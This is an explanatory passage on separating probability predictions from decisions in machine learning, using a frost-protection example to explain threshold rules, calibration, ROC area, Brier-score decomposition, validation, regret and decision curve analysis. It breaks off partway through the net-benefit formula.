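# Separating prediction from decision in machine learning, and how it makes errors measurable

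## What does it mean to separate a prediction from a decision?

Separating prediction from decision means splitting a choice under uncertainty into two steps and recording each. The first step is to estimate how likely an outcome is. The second is to choose what to do about it, given how good or bad each result would be. Most everyday choices combine the two. For example, a doctor who orders a scan has both estimated the chance of disease and weighed the cost of the scan against the harm of missing something, usually without writing either down. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones, makes the steps easy to separate because a model can produce the estimate and a person or an institution can make the choice. Researchers in statistics, economics, medicine and weather forecasting care about the split because it lets them measure mistakes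 that they can't see from the decision alone.

### The terms, with a frost example

A hypothetical fruit grower illustrates the definitions. Each spring evening, the grower can pay 20 to protect the crop overnight, and protection always works. A frost on an unprotected crop destroys fruit worth 100.

A *prediction* is a stated probability or estimate of an unknown outcome, made from the data available at the time, such as "a 30% chance of frost tonight". The outcome may already exist, as when a model estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. The *target* is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. For a fruit grower, it might be whether the nearest weather station recorded a temperature below zero. That target would be a *proxy*, or stand-in, for damage to the fruit, which is what matters to the grower.

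A *decision* is the choice of an action, here protecting or not protecting. It depends on a prediction and on the *payoffs*, the values that someone puts on each combination of action and outcome. The grower has four of them:

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | −20 | −20 |
| Do not protect | −100 | 0 |

These payoffs depend on the price of fruit, the wages of the night crew and how badly the grower needs this year's harvest, none of which is in the weather data. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call the work of setting payoffs "judgment". The payoffs determine a *threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. A *recommendation* is an output that names an action, such as "protect the crop tonight". A system needs a built-in threshold to issue one, so a recommendation already reflects someone's payoffs, which may not be the grower's.

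The EU's AI Act uses both terms, listing "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as outputs that an AI system may generate (quoted in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, 2025).

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Not every decision needs a prediction, and some need more than one. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two hypothetical policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Both could use a study of rain, but the first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second only needs to know how likely rain is.

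The formal version is short. Let $Y$ be the outcome (rain), $X_0$ the thing the policymaker chooses (dance or umbrella), and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff. How the payoff changes with the choice is

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

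The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. This term depends on $Y$, because carrying an umbrella helps if it rains and is a nuisance if it doesn't. Nobody knows $Y$ in the morning, so it has to be predicted. The second term is the indirect effect, which is the change the action causes in the outcome, $\partial Y/\partial X_0$, multiplied by the value of each unit of that change, $\partial\pi/\partial Y$. Estimating $\partial Y/\partial X_0$ requires causal inference, which means working out what would happen with and without the action.

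In each toy case, one term is zero. Umbrellas don't affect whether it rains, so $\partial Y/\partial X_0 = 0$ and only the prediction term is left. A rain dance keeps nobody dry and is assumed to have no other direct effect on the payoff, so $\partial\pi/\partial X_0 = 0$ and only the causal term is left. Economists call this kind of assumption, that something acts by one route only, an *exclusion restriction*.

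A decision needs only a prediction when the action doesn't change the outcome but its value depends on that outcome. A forecast helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella because an umbrella is more useful in rain than in sun. Kleinberg and colleagues add that only the predicted value enters such decisions, so the model that produces it can get causal details wrong. A falling barometer is a good reason to take an umbrella even though the barometer has no effect on the weather. Their examples include choosing which restaurants to inspect, whether to detain or release people awaiting trial, and whether to replace the hip of an elderly patient who may not live long enough to benefit.

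This framework assumes the payoff function is known. That assumption is harmless when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but much less so when deciding bail, because people disagree about how many days in jail are worth preventing one crime.

Whether the causation term vanishes also depends on how one defines $Y$. It vanishes if $Y$ is frost in the open air, which covering the trees doesn't affect, but not if $Y$ is damaged fruit, which covering the trees can reduce. The frost example avoids this problem only because it assumes that protection always works, which is what a causal study would have to establish. A grower who doubts that the heaters work would need an experiment on them as well as a forecast. In bail decisions, detention itself prevents crimes outside the jail, so the outcome to predict is what the person would do if released.

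### The threshold rule

With the causation term out of the way, the grower's problem is arithmetic. Let $p$ be the probability of frost. Protecting costs 20 whatever the weather does. Not protecting costs 100 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, which averages out at $100p$. Protecting is cheaper when

$$100p > 20, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{20}{100} = 0.2.$$

If protection costs $C$ and the possible loss is $L$, the threshold is $C/L$. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. At a probability of exactly 0.2, the grower has no reason to prefer either action. If protection cost more than the fruit was worth, the threshold would be above 1, and protecting the fruit would not be worthwhile whatever the forecast.

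The prediction term in the derivative gives the same answer. Protecting leaves the grower 80 better off on a frosty night (a loss of 20 instead of 100) and 20 worse off on a mild one. The average gain from protecting is $80p - 20(1-p) = 100p - 20$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.2. The threshold depends on the losses from two mistakes. Needless protection wastes 20, and a missed frost loses 80 more than protecting would have, so the threshold is $20/(20+80) = 0.2$.

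A second grower has the same crop on steeper land and pays 50 a night for protection, so this grower's threshold is $50/100 = 0.5$. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of frost, leaving the crop unprotected has an expected cost of 30 for either grower. The first grower protects the crop because protection costs only 20, while the second does not because it costs 50. They act differently on the same forecast, though both believe it and neither has made an error.

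The rule minimises expected cost, so its inputs must be what the results are worth to the person choosing, which may differ from their market value. If losing one harvest would bankrupt the first grower, the loss might count as 200, which would lower the threshold to 0.1. An outsider who knows only the market prices could therefore misjudge the grower's decision.

### What an action cannot show

Suppose a neighbour knows only that a grower left the crop unprotected last night and that frost destroyed it. Something seems to have gone wrong, but the neighbour cannot say what. Several histories fit the same ruined crop:

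| Grower's probability of frost | Cost of protection | Threshold | Was leaving the crop right, given the probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.2 | Yes; if there was a fault, it was in the forecast |
| 30% | 50 | 0.5 | Yes; there may have been no fault at all |
| 30% | 20 | 0.2 | No; the choice was wrong even if the forecast was good |

If a grower who follows the rule does not protect the crop, we learn only that $p$ was no higher than $C/L$. Almost any belief $p$ is consistent with that inequality for some valuation $C/L$. A grower who never protects may think frost is rare or may find protection expensive. The central claim behind separating prediction from decision is that an action depends on both a belief and a valuation, so we cannot tell from the action alone which of the two was wrong.

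We can check a recorded probability separately from any decision based on it. If frost came on about 30% of the nights given a 30% forecast, the forecasts at that level were sound, and if it came on 60%, they were much too low. This check doesn't involve payoffs, so both growers can use it even though they disagree about what to do at 30%. It requires many nights, because a single frost after a 30% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. It also requires the outcome on every night, including those when the growers protected their crops. A thermometer records this for frost, but many other settings have no similar way to observe the outcome regardless of the decision.

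We can also check the decision if both the probability and the payoffs were written down. The third grower in the table had a threshold of 20% and a forecast of 30%, so we can tell before morning that not acting was a mistake.

### Labels that hide a decision

Machine-learning systems often skip the probability and output a class label, such as "frost" or "no frost", "disease" or "no disease". Harrell (2017), in *Classification vs. Prediction*, argues that a label is in effect a decision, made too early and by the wrong person, because turning a probability into a label requires a cut-off, and the cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. That harm differs between users. A probability can serve all of them, including those for whom a label's built-in cut-off is wrong. If a system outputs labels, its builder has to rework the rule whenever the harm from errors changes.

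*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, also divides classification into a statistical problem, learning to predict probabilities, and a decision problem, acting on them. By default, the library's two-class classifiers attach the positive label when the probability exceeds 0.5, which treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. That default fits the second grower exactly, but it would have the first grower leave the crop exposed at 40%. The documentation compares it with a cut-off of about 0.02, tuned to an insurance company's measure of business value. If the probabilities are accurate, a cut-off of 0.02 suits a user for whom a miss is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The default and tuned classifiers produce identical probabilities for every case. Only their labels differ, so anyone who compared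 the labels alone would mistake a difference in how the two mistakes are weighted for a difference in the predictions.

Harrell argues that doctors often don't need a yes or no, though a common objection is that they have to act in the end. At a middling probability, the best choice may be another test, or a low dose that the doctor can change later. A label hides that the case was close. He accepts labels when the data make the answer nearly certain, as when a program reads printed letters. He wants a probability for patients, because two with identical records can easily have different outcomes.

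### Meehl's comparison

The idea of checking predictions separately from decisions is older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared how well experts and simple formulas forecast human behaviour. Recht (2025) revisits the argument in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Meehl's questions begin as decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner on parole, and become beliefs about whether the prisoner will commit crimes if released. These beliefs can be scored against what happened.

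Meehl first compared about 20 studies, and in every one the formula did as well as the experts or better, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). By 1996, Grove and Meehl had 136 studies. The formula did better in 64, the expert did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. In most of these studies the expert had all the information given to the formula and more, and in none was the formula given more than the expert.

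Critics objected that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that a particular delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, regardless of how many similar delinquents reoffend. Meehl granted that an expert may notice something the table lacks. For example, a man who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays will not go this Friday if he has just broken his leg. But Meehl wrote that once the expert uses such an insight to make a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially" by counting how often predictions of that sort come true.

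Recht thinks Meehl's result settles less than it seems to. Meehl's contest includes only questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and it scores everyone on averages. Under those rules, the best possible prediction for people with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. A statistical formula estimates that frequency, so the rules almost guarantee that the formula wins. This argument seems right, but Meehl's result still holds for questions that fit the rules.

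In the earliest study in the collection, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a tally of 21 facts about each Illinois parolee with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. According to Recht, one psychiatrist was right about 85% of the men he called unlikely to violate and 30% of those he called likely. Another was right about 80% and 51%. The first may have been worse at identifying violators, or he may have been more cautious and called men "likely" at a lower probability, which would tend to reduce the share of violators in both groups. Because the psychiatrists gave only labels, not probabilities, we can't tell from these percentages which explanation is right.

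## How is the error of a prediction measured?

If a forecaster writes down probabilities, rather than only labels as Burgess's psychiatrists did, anyone can score them once the outcomes are known, whatever the forecasts were for. The scoring needs some care, because several obvious methods don't distinguish useful forecasts from useless ones.

### Cases the model has not seen

A model's error on the cases used to fit it usually understates its error on new cases. Suppose the fruit grower fits a model to records of 100 past nights. A program that stored each date and whether frost came would reproduce all 100 outcomes but could not predict tomorrow's. Ordinary models have a milder form of this problem, because fitting selects the settings that best match the training cases, and part of that match is due to chance and won't recur in new cases. The understatement tends to be worse when a model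 has many variables and few cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a regression on two variables. It estimates an effect of 1 for the first, give or take 0.001, and an effect of 4 for the second, give or take 10. The 4 fits the training data best, but it is so uncertain that someone who only wants good predictions would shrink it, perhaps to zero. Many machine-learning methods build the shrinking in. Instead of choosing the model $f$ with the smallest squared error, they minimise

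$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda R(f),$$

where $x_i$ is the data on case $i$, $y_i$ is its outcome, $R(f)$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the model's coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by *cross-validation*. They divide the training data into parts, fit the model on all but one part, and see which $\lambda$ best predicts the part they left out.

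Cross-validation uses the left-out parts to choose a model, so the chosen model's error on those parts tends to be slightly lower than its error on new cases. A fair test needs *held-out data*, cases that were not used to fit or choose the model. The average error on these cases estimates the error to expect on new ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions for this estimate to be sound: the test cases must be independent of the model, drawn independently from the same population as the new cases, and sufficiently numerous.

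Ranking models reliably can take a lot of test data. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used a survey of more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds. When the organisers redrew test sets at random from the evaluation data, the top-ranked model for grades changed more than half the time.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal.

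*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) contains an early example of this kind of check. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. A user who knew this could treat a forecast of 80% or more as a 50% chance of rain.

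With so few forecasts, analysts have to group those with similar probabilities to measure calibration, and the calibration error they get depends on how they group them. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) remove this choice by using an algorithm to set the groups, on the assumption that the event doesn't become less frequent as the stated probability rises.

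A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little. Suppose that in a season of 100 nights, the risk of frost is 10% on 50 nights and 40% on the other 50. Forecaster A gives those probabilities. Forecaster B can't tell the nights apart and says 25% every night. On average, 5 frosts come on the low-risk nights and 20 on the high-risk ones, a total of 25 in 100 nights, so B is calibrated too. But B's forecasts give a grower no reason to treat one night differently from another.

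### Ranking and the ROC area

A is better than B at ranking the nights by risk. The usual measure of this is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of frosty nights that the cut-off flags against the share of frost-free nights that it flags. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen frosty night had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen frost-free one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and guessing has an area of 0.5.

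In the average season, A's forecast was 40% on 20 of the 25 frosty nights and 10% on 45 of the 75 frost-free nights. If we pick one frosty and one frost-free night at random, the frosty night has the higher forecast with probability $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. The two forecasts tie with probability $0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6=0.44$. A tie counts as half, so A's ROC area is $0.48+0.22=0.70$. B's forecasts always tie, so B's area is 0.5.

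The area depends only on the order of the forecasts, so Forecaster C, who doubles A's figures to 20% and 80%, also has an area of 0.70. But the grower on steeper land, who protects when the forecast is above 50%, would trust C's 80% and pay 50 to avoid an average loss of 40.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tests a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model had an ROC area of 0.91 on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the area at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the commonly recommended 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

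Some researchers call the ROC area misleading for rare outcomes, partly because it doesn't reflect the difference in harm between false alarms and misses. Van Calster and colleagues reply that a measure of ranking isn't meant to reflect that difference, and add that no ROC area is high enough by itself to make a model useful. Both points seem right, though readers can easily forget the second when a paper reports a high area such as 0.91.

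### Why it pays to state the true probability

Brier wanted a single score for probability forecasts, and he was worried about cheating. Under many scoring systems a forecaster could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what he thought would happen. Brier's remedy now bears his name. Code the outcome $y$ as 1 for frost and 0 for no frost. A stated probability $x$ then costs $(x-y)^2$, and the *Brier score* is the average cost over all cases, so lower is better. (Brier's own version adds the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", which doubles every score.)

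Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of frost is $p$ but states $x$. Frost comes with probability $p$ and costs $(1-x)^2$. No frost comes with probability $1-p$ and costs $x^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 \;=\; x^2-2px+p \;=\; (x-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $x$, and $(x-p)^2$ is zero when $x=p$ and positive otherwise. Stating $p$ is therefore the only way for the forecaster to get the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

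Averaging the absolute difference between $x$ and $y$ can reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. The expected difference is $p(1-x)+(1-p)x=p+(1-2p)x$, which is smallest at $x=0$ whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A forecaster who believed that frost had a 40% chance would minimize it by saying 0%.

Counting wrong labels has a different fault, which is that it ignores how far a probability is from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B both label every night "no frost" and are wrong on about 25 nights in 100, although A's forecasts are more informative. Misstating a probability can't reduce a forecaster's expected number of wrong labels, but it increases that number only if the misstatement crosses 0.5.

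The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a penalty when they compared day-ahead solar-flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts beat Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score, by 0.184 to 0.193, but their logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587.

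Both rankings are valid, because every proper score of this kind is a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, while the logarithmic score puts much more weight near the two ends. Computing a Brier score doesn't require knowing a particular grower's payoffs, but choosing it over another proper score means choosing which users' mistakes count most.

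### Splitting the Brier score

On a night when a calibrated forecaster states $p$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$. Forecaster A's expected score is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ on low-risk nights and $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ on high-risk ones, an average of 0.165. Forecaster B's is $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$ every night, which is 0.0225 higher than A's average.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 where such gaps come from. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. Group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the cases, with stated probability $p_k$ and observed frequency $q_k$, and $\bar q$ is the frequency over all cases. The algebra of the proof above, with $q_k$ in place of the forecaster's belief, gives an average score of $(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$ within the group. Across groups, the average of $q_k(1-q_k)$ equals $\bar q(1-\bar q)$ minus the variance of the $q_k$. Substituting that gives

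$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar q)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar q(1-\bar q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The calibration term is a penalty for probabilities that don't match the frequencies, and its best value is zero. Resolution is the credit for separating riskier cases from safer ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and equals the score of someone who always predicts the overall frequency.

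| Forecaster | States | ROC area | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% or 40% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| B | 25% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| C | 20% or 80% | 0.70 | 0.085 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

A's resolution is $0.5(0.1-0.25)^2+0.5(0.4-0.25)^2=0.0225$, which is the entire difference between A's and B's scores. C separates the nights as well as A does but scores worse than B, and no better than someone who predicts 0% every night.

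*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) derives the same terms more simply. The calibration term is how much the score would improve if we replaced each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. A user with past records can therefore easily correct C's error by reading 80% as 40%. This kind of correction doesn't help B, because replacing a single number with another still wouldn't distinguish one night from the next.

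The solar-flare forecasts show the same trade-off. Dublin's forecasts had a calibration penalty of 0.034 and a resolution of 0.052, while the Korean agency's had 0.007 and 0.035. As issued, the Korean forecasts scored better. After recalibration, Dublin's would score better, at 0.159 against 0.177. However, that calculation corrects the forecasts using the same outcomes it scores them on, which makes both scores look better than they should.

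Comparing scores from different places can be misleading because their uncertainty terms may differ. In a milder valley with frost on 2% of nights, a forecaster who said 2% every night would score 0.0196, far better than A, despite being unable to tell which nights were more likely to have frost. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases. Meteorologists often report a *skill score* instead, which is the share of a reference forecaster's error that the forecast removes. With B as the reference, A removes $0.0225/0.1875$, or 12%.

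A forecast looks better when it is compared with a reference that is easy to beat. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using an error measure in kelvin. After recalibration, their error was about 0.08 K lower than that of the long-run record, but only about 0.04 K lower than that of a simple projection from the previous summer.

All the frost figures are averages over many seasons, and luck affects the scores in any single season. B would outscore A in about 3% of 100-night seasons. Over only 20 nights, 10 of each kind, B would outscore A about 20% of the time.

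### Predicting death after joint replacement

A study of hip and knee replacements by Kleinberg and colleagues applies held-out testing to a medical decision. The operation costs about $15,000, and recovery takes months, so patients who die soon afterwards benefit little. The researchers counted an operation as futile if the patient died between 1 and 12 months after it. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery may have caused some of them, and they wanted to predict how long patients would live rather than the effect of the operation.

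Researchers studied a sample of 7.4 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In 2010, 98,090 of them had a hip or knee replaced. Of these, 1.4% died within a month and 4.2% in the following eleven months. The researchers fitted a penalised regression to 65,395 of the patients and set the penalty by cross-validation within that group. The model used 3,305 variables from insurance claims made before the operation, including age, earlier illnesses and use of health care. They then sorted the other 32,695 patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths.

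| Riskiest patients, by prediction | Observed deaths in months 1–12 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 43.5% |
| 2% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 24.2% |
| 20% | 15.2% |
| 30% | 13.6% |

For the riskiest 1%, the paper's text gives a figure of 56%, but its table gives 43.5%. The table's figure is more reliable because it fits the text's statement that this group accounts for 10% of all futile operations: $43.5/4.2$ is about 10, while 56% would make the share about 13%. It is less clear what the lower rows represent. The text describes them as cumulative groups, but their standard errors are about what one would expect for single percentiles of about 327 patients each.

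Using only data from before surgery, the model picked out a small group of held-out patients whose death rate was ten times the average of 4.2%. The average alone suggests that few of these operations were wasted. The group's high death rate is strong evidence that the model can rank patients by risk, but it isn't evidence of calibration, because the table gives the patients' ranks and not their predicted probabilities.

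The researchers also simulated a policy of replacing the riskiest 10% with eligible patients who hadn't had the operation, starting from those at the median predicted risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died in that period, nearly four in five of those replaced.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on payoffs, which the held-out test doesn't measure. It also depends on whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery than others. The researchers looked for signs of this in visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections, which varied little with predicted risk. They acknowledge that some operations may have followed fractures, and that those patients might not have been able to wait.

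### How far a score carries

The joint-replacement model's test patients came from the same year and the same insurance programme as its training patients. Medical researchers call a test on such patients *internal validation*. It gives no direct evidence about the model's error on patients a decade later or in another country. Measuring that error requires *external validation*, a test on people from a different place, period or setting.

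How well a model ranks patients by risk can depend heavily on the hospital where it is tested. Epic, a company that makes hospital records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an ROC area between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an area of 0.65. Individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

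Test data can also become less reliable with reuse. Researchers have developed image-recognition models for years against ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and each published result influenced the next design, so later models were no longer independent of the test set. When a group rebuilt the collection by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, the drop was smaller for newer models, whereas overuse of the old test set would be expected to produce a larger drop for them. The group attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures. The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but less helpful to someone who compares a probability with a threshold, since that requires the probability itself to be right.

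A model's score doesn't justify using the model, even if the score holds up in a new setting. All these measures need a recorded outcome for each test case, and they count errors only against that record. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a score to using the model as a separate inference with its own conditions. For example, the decision rule must reflect the value of the results and be fair across groups. Van Calster and colleagues likewise reject the argument that good ranking and calibration make a model fit to guide ovarian surgery.

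*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's ROC areas were between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the first version's. But only a small share of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and staff faced a heavy load of alerts.

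## How can a decision be judged apart from the prediction behind it?

A hospital can know how well its sepsis model ranks patients without knowing whether its staff respond sensibly to the alerts. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that evaluations should treat the prediction, the final decision and the outcome separately. They say that most of these prediction systems are tested only for predictive accuracy, and that some that predict well fail to improve anyone's outcomes. The Brier score evaluates the prediction, but judging the decision requires a measure that uses payoffs.

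### Splitting the regret

*Regret* is the extra expected cost of what someone did compared with the best they could have done by a stated standard. For a fruit grower, the best available forecast, used properly, is a fairer standard than perfect foresight. A grower with perfect foresight would protect the crop only on the 25 frosty nights of an average season, and would spend 500. Measuring growers against that would blame them for weather nobody could have forecast perfectly.

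In the 100-night season described earlier, the best available forecast is A's, which gives a 10% chance of frost on 50 nights and a 40% chance on the other 50. The first grower, whose threshold is 0.2, follows the rule by paying 1,000 to protect the crop on the 50 high-risk nights. On the other 50 nights the crop is unprotected, and an average of 5 frosts cost 500, bringing the total to 1,500.

Now take a grower who relies on some forecast $F$ and ends up with an expected cost of $K$. Let $K_F$ be the expected cost of following the threshold rule with forecast $F$, and $K_A$ the cost of following it with A's forecast, which is 1,500. Then

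$$\underbrace{K-K_A}_{\text{regret}}=\underbrace{(K_F-K_A)}_{\text{from the forecast}}+\underbrace{(K-K_F)}_{\text{from the decision}}.$$

Part of the loss comes from relying on a worse forecast, even when the decision-maker uses it correctly. The rest comes from not taking the action that was best given the forecast and the payoffs.

Forecaster B says 25% every night. Some growers act only above 50%, perhaps because their software labels a night "frost" only above that level. That gives four cases:

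| Forecast | Grower protects above | Nights protected | Expected cost | Regret from the forecast | Regret from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 50% | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 20% | 100 | 2,000 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 2,500 | 500 | 500 |

The two growers who wait for a forecast of 50% never protect the crop, because neither forecast goes that high. They do the same thing every night and each pay 2,500, so only their recorded forecasts can distinguish them. The grower with A's forecast could have saved 1,000 by acting on it correctly, paying 1,500 instead. The one with B's forecast could have saved only 500, because B's forecasts don't show which nights are riskier.

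The even split in the last case depends on a convention. If this grower switched to A's forecast and still waited for 50%, the bill would stay at 2,500, so one could argue that the forecast cost nothing and the rule cost 1,000. The formula instead measures the forecast's cost by what someone who used it properly would lose. This seems the better convention for judging the grower, who couldn't have known which nights were the 40% ones.

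The decision's share can also be negative. If the grower on steeper land, who pays 50 for protection, follows Forecaster C's doubled figures, he protects on the 80% nights, at an expected cost of 3,000 for the season. If he ignores C and never protects, his expected cost is 2,500, the lowest he could achieve with A's forecast. The forecast's share is then 500 and the decision's is −500, because ignoring the forecast cancelled its error. The decision's share can't be negative on average if the forecast is calibrated and the grower has no relevant information beyond it.

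### Good decisions with bad outcomes

If a grower's threshold for protecting a crop is a 20% chance of frost, leaving it exposed when the chance is 40% is a mistake. But on 60% of such nights no frost comes, and the grower saves the cost of protection. Someone who graded decisions by their outcomes would therefore usually mark this one correct.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) imagine an experiment in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. They argue that taking one on a day that turns out dry isn't necessarily an error, and that the researcher should ask whether the choice had the best expected payoff given the forecast.

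Averaging over many decisions helps, but slowly. The number of frosts in a season has a variance of $50\times0.1\times0.9+50\times0.4\times0.6=16.5$. A grower who never protects therefore has an average bill of 2,500 per season, with a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{16.5}$, or about 406. In about 9% of seasons, this grower pays less than the 2,000 that it costs to protect every night. Estimating the average bill with a standard error of 100 would take 16 or 17 seasons if nights were independent, but real frosts often come in cold spells, so it would probably take longer.

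Comparing two rules on the same nights removes much of the noise. With A's forecast, the 20% rule and waiting for 50% lead to different actions only on the 50 high-risk nights. Waiting costs an average of 1,000 more per season, with a standard deviation of about 346, and is cheaper in fewer than one season in a thousand.

Recorded probabilities remove the rest of the noise. Each time the grower leaves the crop exposed at a 40% chance of frost, the expected loss from the mistake is $100\times0.4-20=20$, which we can calculate before morning. Over 50 such nights, the expected loss totals 1,000, however many frosts occur. This calculation assumes the forecast is calibrated, and checking that takes many outcomes. But every grower in the valley can use the same long record of forecasts and frosts, including those who have made only a few decisions.

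### When nobody has stated the payoffs

All of this needs a threshold, and since few people write theirs down, the simplest way to find it is to ask. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor deciding which men with a raised PSA (a blood marker used to screen for prostate cancer) should have a biopsy. The doctor would do a biopsy if the risk of high-grade cancer were 99%, but not if it were 1%. An interviewer can move the two figures towards each other until the doctor is unsure, and that risk is the threshold. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

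Another approach is to infer the threshold from past choices. If a grower with A's forecast protects on every 40% night and on no 10% night, the threshold presumably lies between 0.1 and 0.4. But this only works if we assume the grower believed the forecast and followed the rule, so we can't use the result to show that the grower broke the rule. A grower who never protects would get an inferred threshold of at least 0.4 and a regret of zero, even if the true threshold was 0.2. Past choices can still expose inconsistency, since a grower who protects at 10% but not at 40%, with the same costs and no other information, is making a mistake whatever the threshold is.

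An inferred threshold may also depend on a prediction. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack but in 1% of patients causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking when a patient's risk of one is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold is 5%. Two doctors with the same values could therefore use different thresholds because they disagree about how well the drug works, and a clinical trial could show which of them is right.

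### Net benefit

If the payoffs remain unknown, researchers can show the results for a range of thresholds and let readers find their own. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to do this that needs only the data on which the model is tested. For each threshold $p_t$, suppose that users act whenever the predicted probability is at least $p_t$. Count the true positives (TP), where they acted and the event occurred, and the false positives (FP), where they acted and it didn't. With $n$ cases, the *net benefit* is

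$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

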